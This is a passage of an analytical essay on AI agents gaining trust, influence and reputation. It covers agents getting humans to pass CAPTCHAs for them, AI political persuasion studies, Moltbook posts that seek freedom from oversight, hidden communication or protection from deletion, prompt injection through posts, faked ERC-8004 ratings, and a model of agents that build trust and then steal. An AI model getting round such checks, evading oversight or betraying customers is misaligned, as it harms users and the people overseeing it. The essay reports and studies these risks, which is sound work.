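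The Village agents repeatedly ran into this kind of barrier. Some services required a phone number or an identity document, and others used CAPTCHAs that most of the agents could not solve. The Claude models also tended to refuse to tick a box declaring that they were not robots. Popularity does not get an agent past such checks directly, but a friendly human can complete them on its behalf. Viewers coached the agents through CAPTCHAs, and one of the 2026 donors verified a Gemini agent's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting from a personal X account.

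An AI agent with a budget could buy the same kind of help by hiring somebody whose account is already in good standing, without building up its own. In 190 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks, about a quarter, the worker had to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account, and in 241 they had to prove who they were. Most of these listings carried the human label, so these counts don't measure what AI agents are buying.

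People seem more careful about giving AI agents access than about giving them time. Schiavo gave the agents an evening and offered to buy them a cake, but she did not trust Claude with her credit card. A wasted evening is a small, known loss, while misuse of the card could cost her much more. If others feel the same way, agents will find it easier to get people to volunteer than to share their passwords.

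Agents probably gain access most often when their users let them act without asking. Coding agents often ask before they run a command or change a file, and the user can usually tell them to stop asking. If people do this more as they gain experience with an agent, they may trust it after seeing it do good work, or they may simply be tired of clicking "approve". The agent may also have improved over the same months, so that even a wary new user would let it do more.

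We could separate these explanations by watching how users respond to changes in the agent. If they trust it because of its record, they should go back to checking each step after it makes a serious mistake. If they approve out of habit, they should approve just as freely when someone swaps in a worse model. If the cause is better models, an upgrade should make new users more relaxed as well as old ones. It would also matter whether people who stop approving each step still watch the work and interrupt it, since they would then be supervising the agent in a different way rather than giving up supervision. An agent that gains permissions because its user is tired of checking can do just as much with them as one that earned them, but it has not gained a reputation that it could take to another user.

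Strangers can earn access more formally in open-source software projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. A project's maintainers review each proposed change and may eventually let a contributor with a good record make changes without review. A human contributor once used trust earned this way to gain control of a widely used project. An AI agent could build such a record much faster than a person because it can offer fixes to hundreds of projects at once.

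A long list of accepted fixes is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because a maintainer who reads each change line by line before accepting it relies on the code and hardly at all on its author. The maintainer shows trust by reviewing the author's changes less carefully or letting the author make changes directly.

So far, AI agents have demonstrably received small donations, some unpaid work and a few favours with accounts, mostly from people who were already watching them. Agents can also advertise for paid workers, though there is little public proof that workers have finished these jobs. Some people fear that an agent could patiently earn control of important software and then misuse it, but only humans are known to have done this.

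## Can an AI's audience be turned into political influence?

It should be easier to persuade followers to vote for a candidate than to do an afternoon's work. For someone who already intends to vote, choosing the candidate a favourite persona recommends takes no extra time or effort. Most of the evidence on how often followers do this is about human celebrities.

### A million votes for Obama

In May 2007 the American talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama, who was running against Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination. Winfrey had never endorsed a candidate before, but many of her fans bought what she recommended. *Anna Karenina* sold about 12,000 copies in the three months before she picked it for her book club and 643,000 in the three months after. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, estimate that Winfrey's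 endorsement won Obama about a million votes.

Oprah Winfrey's fans might have preferred Obama even without her endorsement, which makes its effect hard to estimate. Garthwaite and Moore therefore measured her popularity by her magazine's circulation per adult in each county in 2005, before she had any public link to his campaign. Using data from 2,610 counties, they modelled the log odds of Obama's vote share *v*, ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)), as a function of the magazine's circulation, the state, and many county characteristics such as race, age, income and education. In states that held primary elections, 10% higher circulation was associated with an extra 0.34 percentage points of the vote for Obama.

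They used the model to predict each county's vote with and without the endorsement, and the differences added up to 1,015,559 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,123 to 1,596,995. Even the low end exceeds Obama's 278,966-vote lead over Clinton in the states they covered. Winfrey's show had about 8 million viewers a day, so the central estimate is roughly one vote for every eight viewers.

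Garthwaite and Moore also looked for the same pattern where it should not appear. The magazine's circulation did not predict the Democratic vote in Senate elections from 2002 to 2006, or how liberal a district's member of Congress was. After the endorsement, the number of donors to Obama grew faster in counties where the magazine was popular, but the number of donors to two Republican candidates did not.

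Some of these checks are weak. Circulation did not predict Obama's vote in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois either, but that test covered only 102 counties, and its margin of error is too wide to rule out an effect several times the size of the 2008 one. The turnout result is also strange. By the same method, the endorsement brought out 2.2 million extra voters, more than twice as many as it won for Obama, so his rivals would have gained votes from it too. Garthwaite and Moore suggest that fans may have persuaded other people to vote, or that the endorsement made voting itself seem more important. Another possibility is that voters in these counties were excited about the 2008 race for reasons the model doesn't account for, which would also cast doubt on the estimate of a million votes for Obama. Moore placed less emphasis on the exact number, according to CBS News.

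Garthwaite and Moore regard their figure as an upper bound on what a celebrity can do, because few people are as popular as Winfrey and the candidates in that primary had nearly the same policies. When Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite told Northwestern University that the 2008 contest had been more about who the candidates were. Endorsements from less popular celebrities may have no effect. A 2010 study mentioned by KQED found that support from George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates.

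At Winfrey's rate, Truth Terminal's quarter of a million followers would yield about 31,000 votes. Even if every follower were an American voter, that would be an average of only about 600 votes per state. An online persona's followers live all over the world, and most can't vote in any particular election. A persona popular in one town might matter more in that town's council election than a much more famous persona would.

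### Creators who rarely talk about politics

Winfrey's fans had known her for two decades, mostly for things other than politics. A field experiment during the 2024 US election campaign tested whether newer and much less famous people can build similar trust. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged about two-thirds of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December.

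They assigned these participants at random to one of three kinds of creator. Some creators mostly covered politics, from a progressive point of view. Others mostly posted about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities, but a non-profit programme paid them to make around ten videos each on issues such as health-care costs and climate change. The third kind posted almost nothing political and served as a comparison. To get people to watch, the researchers offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political material. The main results come from this group, who watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

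Participants who followed either kind of progressive creator ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those who followed the non-political creators, partly because the comparison group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this group moved because the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. Followers of the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Harris. These effects are small but larger than those of typical campaign advertising and canvassing.

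The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect as the political ones, though only 20% of their videos were political, against 77% for the political creators. If participants watched a typical mix, they saw about 13 political videos from five apolitical creators, or about 50 from five political ones, so each political video from an apolitical creator had perhaps four times the effect. Participants also rated the apolitical creators as more trustworthy, and those who felt most connected to their assigned creators changed their views the most. Chmel and colleagues conclude that within a few months the creators had formed parasocial bonds, in which followers feel they have a relationship with someone who doesn't know them, and that these bonds made the creators more believable.

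That may be right, but there are other explanations. The first dozen political videos probably change people's minds more than the next forty, whoever makes them. The non-profit programme checked the apolitical creators' political videos for accuracy and gave the creators feedback, so those videos may have been better. And although the researchers could randomly assign people to creators, they could not control who would feel connected to those creators.

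If trust does explain the result, an operator could easily exploit it by running an AI cooking or comedy persona for a year and then having it occasionally mention an election. But followers might not tolerate much of this. Chmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and York, which found that loyal followers disengaged from Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began.

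A month of exposure may also be too short. Chmel and colleagues report that *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), a month-long experiment with college students, found no change in the students' attitudes. Even in the longer experiment, following creators had no detectable effect on voter registration, turnout or protest attendance, although Chmel and colleagues note that turnout in 2024 was already very high.

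### Persuasion without a following

AI models can persuade people who have never heard of them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a chatbot for about nine minutes. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved ratings by an average of 11.8 points compared with a control group, which doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

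The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked 27% better than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Lin and colleagues found similar effects on support for candidates in a December 2025 *Nature* paper. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short conversations with chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The experiments involved about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points out of 100 towards Harris, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. According to PsyPost, about a third of the shift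 remained when the team contacted participants again weeks later. Nature Asia cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

Even very skilled humans are less persuasive than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 56 elite debaters, who each prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. But the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

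These results are evidence against the idea that political influence depends on a good reputation. The chatbots had no following and no record that participants could check, yet they persuaded people more, at least in the short run, than months of following creators usually does. This comparison is rough because the studies measure different things. An AI's biggest advantage also seems to come from long, fact-filled replies to one person at a time, which a persona can't use when it posts jokes to its whole audience.

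### What would followers add?

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk to a chatbot about politics. Few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot about a topic such as electoral reform. A persona with an audience already has people's attention without paying for it.

An audience's attention may be what political persuaders most lack. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The choice of persuasion strategy made little difference, as all eight strategies in the second experiment raised the share by between 16 and 24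 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may therefore be getting people to engage in the first place.

In the petition experiments, the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but they got signatures mainly from people who did. This suggests that a persona would change few minds among followers who already share its outlook, but it might get many of them to act.

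This seems to conflict with the creators' failure to raise turnout. One difference is that the chatbots asked people to do a specific one-minute task and gave them a link to do it immediately, while the creators talked about issues over several months and left their followers to register, find a polling place and go there. An AI persona could combine both approaches by gathering an audience with videos and then talking to each follower privately on the day a petition opens, which no human creator would have time to do.

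Public posts would also have some effect. In the 2025 experiments, some participants only read a 200-word AI-written message. Conversation with the same models was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies the message alone moved people by about 7 points. People skimming their feeds would pay less attention than paid participants, but a persona can reach all its followers with one post.

A persona can also talk to the same people repeatedly, which a chatbot in an experiment usually cannot. Suppose each conversation moves someone by *e* points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects of separate conversations add up. After many monthly conversations, the total shift just after the latest one approaches *e* / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67*e*. Repetition would then add at most two-thirds to the effect of a single conversation, and probably less, since people get tired of hearing the same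 case. On these assumptions, being able to reach followers the day before the vote would be more useful than having talked to them all year.

It is much less clear whether people would believe a persona more because they already trust it. The chatbot experiments compare models and strategies, and the creator experiment compares creators who make different videos, so none of them isolates the effect of trust. A direct test would show a persona's followers the same arguments from the same model, with half seeing them under the persona's name and half under an unknown name. If both groups were equally persuaded, the political value of a following would lie only in the attention it provides.

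Trust could matter more for claims that people can't easily check. David Rand, who co-wrote both 2025 papers, warned in a release on AIhub that the chatbots' claims were not necessarily accurate, and that even accurate ones can mislead by leaving things out. A good reputation might also be a constraint, because a persona with years of followers has more to lose than an anonymous bot when somebody catches it in a falsehood. It may therefore have to persuade with fewer and better facts.

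Some kinds of influence need no audience. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Inequality* that well-resourced actors could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. Officials are required to read the submissions, and an unknown agent can submit one as easily as a famous persona can. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study of experts that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign can do this with a list of phone numbers, without using a persona that has a following.

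### AI candidates and an AI minister

A few people have tried to put an AI persona into office. In Britain's general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to voters and collected their policy ideas. If elected, Endacott would have held the seat himself, and he promised to vote in Parliament as the system's users decided. He received 179 votes and came last.

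The following month Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make the decisions. Miller was the legal candidate and would have had to sign everything. VIC ran on technology from OpenAI, a company in another state. Before voting began, OpenAI said it had taken action against the bot because its rules did not allow political campaigning. Miller received 327 votes in the primary, about 3% of the vote.

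News media around the world covered both candidates, but most people reading about them lived outside the places where they ran. Neither bot had a record of governing or a loyal local following. These campaigns are therefore better evidence that novelty alone doesn't win elections than that a trusted persona couldn't win one.

Albania's AI minister got its title without any votes. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister who would oversee public tenders and free them of corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal authority. Diella's persona was still useful to him, because many people expect a machine not to take bribes, and his government could benefit from that expectation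 whether or not the software justified it.

### Companies that ask their users to lobby

A company can also mobilise its users without a persona. On 7 March 2024 the video app TikTok showed American users a notice urging them to phone their representatives in Congress. A House committee was about to vote on a bill that would force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, and enough of them called to overwhelm congressional phone lines.

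The committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0. The full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65, and a version of it became law in April. TikTok had shown that it could get people to act within hours, which is more than the creators in the 2024 experiment managed. But Congress wanted to take that power away from TikTok's owner, and some lawmakers, worried that a foreign-owned company could influence so many Americans, said the calls had strengthened their case.

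TikTok's popularity may have helped it more in the long run. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he delayed enforcement of the law. He had said that he had a soft spot for the app because he believed it had helped him with young voters. It's unclear how much this affected his decision, but it suggests that politicians may treat a company better when they hope to win over its users than when those users have just flooded their offices with calls.

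An AI developer with as many users could send them the same kind of notice. Some users have already organised without being asked, as in the Keep4o protest, though they were protesting against OpenAI itself for withdrawing a model they were fond of. A developer could also go beyond a notice like TikTok's and have its chatbot argue the company's case whenever somebody asks about AI regulation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Users can recognise a notice telling them to phone Congress as lobbying, but they would find it much harder to spot a slight bias in the answer to a question they had asked.

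## Is standing among other AI agents worth anything?

The followers, donors and voters in the cases so far were people. Since January 2026, AI agents have also been able to gain followers among other agents on the forum Moltbook and collect ratings in public registries. Few agents have their own money, so a good reputation among them is worth something only if they can spend their owners' money, pass work along or change what their owners do.

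### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It looks much like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people read. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an AI agent running on its user's computer.

An owner has to send the agent to Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The owner installs a file that tells the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads the latest instructions from Moltbook's server and carries them out. It reads the feed and may comment or write a post. Agents can also vote posts and comments up or down, earn karma as on Reddit, and follow each other. The feed ranks posts by score.

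The site had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February (Li, Ma and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). Far fewer people were behind them. When the site claimed 1.5 million agents, the security firm Wiz found its database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human accounts in it, or one for every 88 agents. Most registered agents also did very little. In 40 days of data, Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 accounts that had ever posted.

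It's harder to say how many of the active accounts were agents acting on their own. Agents post at fairly even intervals when they follow their scheduled heartbeat, but not when their owners prompt them now and then. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the mean gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. A 44-hour shutdown gave this method some support. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

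But scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. The busiest had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do. So some of the accounts Li classed as human-influenced are probably bots that work in bursts.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr (Sriram, 2026, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*). Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Meta seems to have wanted the founders and a way to reach many agents at once, and nothing suggests that it cared which agents were popular. If the agents' popularity raised the price,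 the money went to the site's owners rather than to the agents.

### Do power-seeking posts win votes?

The most worrying claim about status on the forum comes from PropensityLabs, in *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*. PropensityLabs, which measures risky tendencies in AI models, had Google's model Gemini judge the 1,000 most upvoted posts from the site's first days. Gemini was to ignore abstract talk about the outside world and flag only posts that tried to gain influence on Moltbook itself. It flagged 93 posts by 65 accounts:

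- 55 proposed changing the forum's rules or structure to give agents more authority.
- 16 sought resources such as moderator rights or karma.
- 8 sought freedom from human oversight.
- 7 tried to protect an account from bans or deletion.
- 7 tried to hide communication from humans.

The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes and twice as many comments as the others. Their authors had about twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers.

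PropensityLabs also reports that these 65 accounts, 0.52% of the total, had received 64% of all upvotes on the platform. That share mostly follows from how PropensityLabs found the accounts. It could only flag accounts that had written at least one of the most upvoted posts, and by one count that Li and colleagues cite, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the votes. The sampling also weakens the other comparisons. It left out power-seeking posts that nobody upvoted, so we can't tell whether power-seeking posts do better on average.

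One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote about 21 of the flagged posts (23%), mostly to recruit agents into a "Coalition" free of human oversight. That account's popularity, whatever its cause, would noticeably raise the average. Gemini may also have flagged too many posts. The examples of concealment include lobster emojis as a possible secret signal, but agents on the site had already founded a religion about crustaceans, so the emojis may have been innocent. PropensityLabs reports no check of the labels against human judgement.

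Humans may have prompted many of the posts. Li traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent, while four began with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. If owners told their agents to write manifestos because manifestos get attention, we can learn little from the votes about what agents would do by themselves.

Style could explain much of the difference in comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 84.8% of posts longer than 500 words drew a response, compared with 16.6% of posts of ten words or fewer, and posts that lay out a plan to take over a forum are rarely that short. Length explains the upvotes poorly, though, since its correlation with them was only 0.06.

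Fake votes are a better candidate there. In its first days the site didn't limit how fast an account could act, and one person could control hundreds of agents. Some karma totals look wrong. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 235,000 points and four posts. The most upvoted post on the site had 7,858 votes, so four posts that successful would have earned about 31,000. The account could also have earned points from comments, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

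Any of these problems could produce a difference as small as 1.5-fold. The difference would be more convincing if it remained without Senator_Tommy, and between posts of similar length by the same author. PropensityLabs also checked whether agents that had seen power-seeking posts began to imitate them, and found no sign of this.

### Do agents respond to votes?

A reputation can influence agents only if they notice it. On most of Zerhoudi and colleagues' measures, Moltbook's agents hardly notice each other. Of the agents whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in the thread themselves. In 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply. When one agent responded to another, the other responded back only 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

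Agents did react to their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but advice to upvote good posts did almost nothing until the site made voting an explicit step in the checklist. An upvote may therefore mean only that an agent had reached that step. Zerhoudi and colleagues also say the agents have no lasting memory between sessions, although *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists a memory file among the files owners set up. An agent that can't remember which authors it found useful can judge them only by karma score.

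*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on 148,000 agents, concludes instead that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, it calculates the share of posts that came after the agent's most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with little.

Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If votes had no effect, an agent's best post would be equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, and on average a share of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of its posts would come after it. That share is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. The 35% is therefore roughly what we should expect from agents that post only three or four times. The 60% is higher than chance would give for any number of posts, but many popular agents may have had their biggest success in the site's first week, when public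 interest peaked, and then carried on posting.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their self-descriptions. After their most upvoted post, 71% of agents wrote posts that fitted their description less well. This too could have a cause other than the upvotes. More than half of all posts in the data were nearly identical messages that created units of a home-made currency, mbc-20, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. An agent whose most upvoted post came in January and who started posting these messages in February would seem to have changed because of the votes.

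### Did karma buy anything outside the forum?

There is little sign that standing among other agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, was worth anything beyond attention. Moltbook doesn't pay agents to take part. Karma does seem to bring an agent more attention on the forum, since it was the best single predictor of whether a post got a response. A memecoin linked to the site rose by 1,800%, but its buyers were betting on public excitement about AI and didn't need to know which agents had the most karma.

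One owner interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) wanted to find customers and thought the agent might serve as a "brand ambassador", while another called his use of Moltbook purely an experiment. Agents in the AI Village promoted their second fundraiser mostly to other agents and raised $510, which gives some idea of the likely returns.

An audience of agents could be more valuable to an attacker. OpenClaw agents can read and manage files on their owners' computers and connect to messaging apps, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). An attacker can hide instructions in a post in the hope that agents reading it will obey them, a technique called prompt injection. One analysis that Li cites found such instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook content. A popular account could put them in front of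 more agents and, if the agents obeyed, gain access to their owners' files. But an attacker doesn't need a popular account to reach agents. *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the site's checks on who was an agent and flooded the feed.

### A public register of ratings

Ratings should matter more when agents buy services from each other. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, the day after Moltbook opened. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three parts:

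- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that says what it offers and where to reach it. The entry is a token that its owner can sell or give away.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each item is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". Anyone may rate an agent except its own owner or operators.
- The validation registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, but by May 2026 nobody had put it into use on the three blockchains in the study.

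An agent that needs a document translated might look up translators in the registry, compare their average ratings, and send the job to the one rated highest. It would then pay through x402, which lets software pay as part of an ordinary web request, and leave a rating for the next customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which x402 makes the payment and ERC-8004 helps each side decide whether to trust the other. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a good record brings in business. For that to happen here, customers have to consult the ratings and have some reason to believe them.

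So far they have little reason. Xiong and colleagues collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
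| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents offered anything. On Base, where Xiong and colleagues could match some payments to agents, agents had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74.

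Reviewers were flagged as coordinated when the same account had first funded their wallets. This probably catches some innocent people, since strangers who withdraw from the same exchange could look connected. But other evidence also casts doubt on the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, an average of 387 each. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 normally uses, so very few of the rest can have been paying customers.

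Cheating is easy because the registry's own summary score is a plain average of ratings that have almost no limits. A single reviewer can move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t* by submitting a rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would help only a little, because an agent with ten ratings that average 80 could still reach 90 with ten fake ratings of 100, which cost less than three cents on Base.

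ERC-8004 is designed for customers to choose which reviewers to count and for other services to calculate better scores. One such service, Helixa, already ignores the plain average and calculates its own score. If more customers rely on services like this, an agent's standing will depend on a private company's formula, even though the ratings are public.

### Reputation capture

If the ratings did become believable, well-rated agents could get more work, which would bring them more ratings, and newcomers would struggle to get a first customer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this "reputation capture" when it entrenches an agent's position regardless of the quality of its work. They present it as a theoretical risk that nobody has yet seen at scale.

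In human markets, limited time keeps the top-rated worker from taking every job. The best-rated plumber in town is soon fully booked, so other plumbers get the remaining jobs and earn ratings of their own. An AI agent, however, can take on many jobs at once by running more copies.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a job market in which the platform scores each agent's bid as *q*^0.6 × *x*^−0.4, where *q* is the agent's reputation and *x* is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 can therefore charge 84% more than one with 0.6 and still get the same score. When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won a disproportionate share. Shares were more equal when there were more types of job, because agents built a separate reputation for each type. The Gini coefficient, which is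 0 when shares are equal and 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64.

This simulation shows work becoming concentrated, but it isn't good evidence that bad agents could stay on top. Each new result reduces the weight of earlier ones by 15%, so an agent's reputation never rests on more than the equivalent of about seven jobs. A long record protects an agent much more under a plain average like ERC-8004's. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 95 could do poor work on its next 100 jobs, be rated 50 on each, and still average almost 91.

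For now, fake ratings are so cheap that no honest agent's lead in the ERC-8004 registry is safe. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting a rating only with proof of a payment or a completed task, and requiring reviewers to risk a deposit. That would make ratings harder to fake, but a newcomer with no customers would have no way to get its first rating, and established agents would be harder to displace. Registries could offset this by letting new agents prove themselves on standard tests. Agents that choose to train can do this in Chiu and colleagues' simulation.

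## When does an agent gain more by betraying trust than by keeping it?

Even if nobody could fake a rating, an agent could do honest work for a year and then run off with the money its good ratings had attracted from customers. Gatta and colleagues work out when this would pay better than staying honest.

### What honesty and cheating pay

In the model, an agent's volume of business per period, *v*, depends on how favourable its ratings are (*F*) and how much evidence supports them (*M*), both on a scale from 0 to 1. In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats.

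An honest agent earns *fv* − *aκₛv* − *c*(*q*):

- *f* is the agent's fee, as a share of the business it handles.
- *κₛ* is the stake, a deposit that the agent has to put up, also as a share of the business. *a* is what the agent loses per period by tying up each dollar of it.
- *q* is the quality of the work and *c*(*q*) is what that quality costs. Better work pays only later, through better ratings.

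An agent that cheats gets (*θ* − *κₛ*)*v* − *κᵣ*:

- *θ* is the share of the business that the agent can steal. It is high for an agent that holds its clients' savings, and close to zero for a translator whose clients pay after delivery.
- The agent forfeits its stake, so *κₛ* comes off what it steals.
- *κᵣ* is the cost of getting back into business, for example by setting up a new identity.

After cheating, the agent continues with a worse reputation, either under its old name with a bad rating or under a new name with almost no record. A discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, converts next period's money into its value today. The agent cheats if the amount it steals plus the discounted value of the worse reputation exceeds its honest income plus the discounted value of a good reputation.

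### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that customers entrust an agent with business worth 100 per period. The agent charges a 5% fee and could steal half of the business. Starting again costs 10, there is no stake, and *β* is 0.9. We ignore the cost of quality and assume that the honest agent's business stays the same.

Honest work then earns 5 per period, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 today if it continues forever. Cheating yields 50 − 10 = 40 at once, plus 0.9 times the value of a fresh start. Cheating is therefore more profitable when a fresh start is worth more than (50 − 40) / 0.9, or about 11.

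If a new name's volume of business also stayed constant, the name would be worth 11 once customers entrusted it with about 22 per period. So the agent gains more by cheating if its next identity can attract more than about 22% of its present business from the start. It would then do best to steal again under each new name, because theft would still gain it more than honesty.

A better reputation raises both payoffs. If the agent's business doubles to 200, honesty is worth 100 and cheating yields 90 plus the value of a fresh start. The gap is still 10, so the agent is as tempted as before. This holds only because, with these numbers, stealing half of the business once is worth exactly as much as collecting 5% of it forever. The table shows how valuable a fresh start must be at other fees for cheating to be more profitable than honesty.

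| Fee | Business of 50 | Business of 100 | Business of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.6 | 0 | cheating always pays |
| 5% | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 6% | 16.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |

Success gives the agent more reason to stay honest if its fee is 6%, but makes it more likely to steal if the fee is 4%. At the lower fee, customers who look for the best-rated agent will find the one with the strongest motive to steal from them.

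### When success makes cheating more tempting

Gatta and colleagues prove the general rule for reputations that change very slowly. Without a stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if the amount a single theft takes per unit of business, *θ*, is greater than what all future fees would bring in, *f* / (1 − *β*). Higher fees and more patience (a higher *β*) both favour honesty. They suggest that *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so an agent with a steady stream of small jobs should be safer to trust than one that gets a large job once a year.

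In the paper's baseline, the agent can steal 70% of the business, the fee is 6%, and starting again costs 5% of the maximum volume. With *β* at 0.9, the paper's formula implies that the agent stays honest until it handles about 45% of the maximum volume, and then cheats.

The rule gets less reliable when reputations change faster. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. When each period's results had a weight of 0.001 in the agent's reputation, the formula almost matched the computer solution. As they raised the weight to 0.1 and 0.2, the formula matched less well, and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. We therefore shouldn't conclude that well-known agents are generally the most dangerous.

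They also find that cheating is profitable in fewer situations when the cheat has to start again under a new name than when it can continue under the old one with a bad rating. This is because, in their calculations, a new name starts with *F* and *M* at 0.01, while one bad rating hardly damages an established name. If the latest rating has a weight of 10%, even a rating of zero lowers *F* by only 10%, and with their formula for *v* the agent loses about 5% of its business.

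The model treats these as separate cases, but a real cheat could often choose whichever costs less. A rating system would therefore have to make theft ruinous for the old name and also keep new names from attracting much business.

### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

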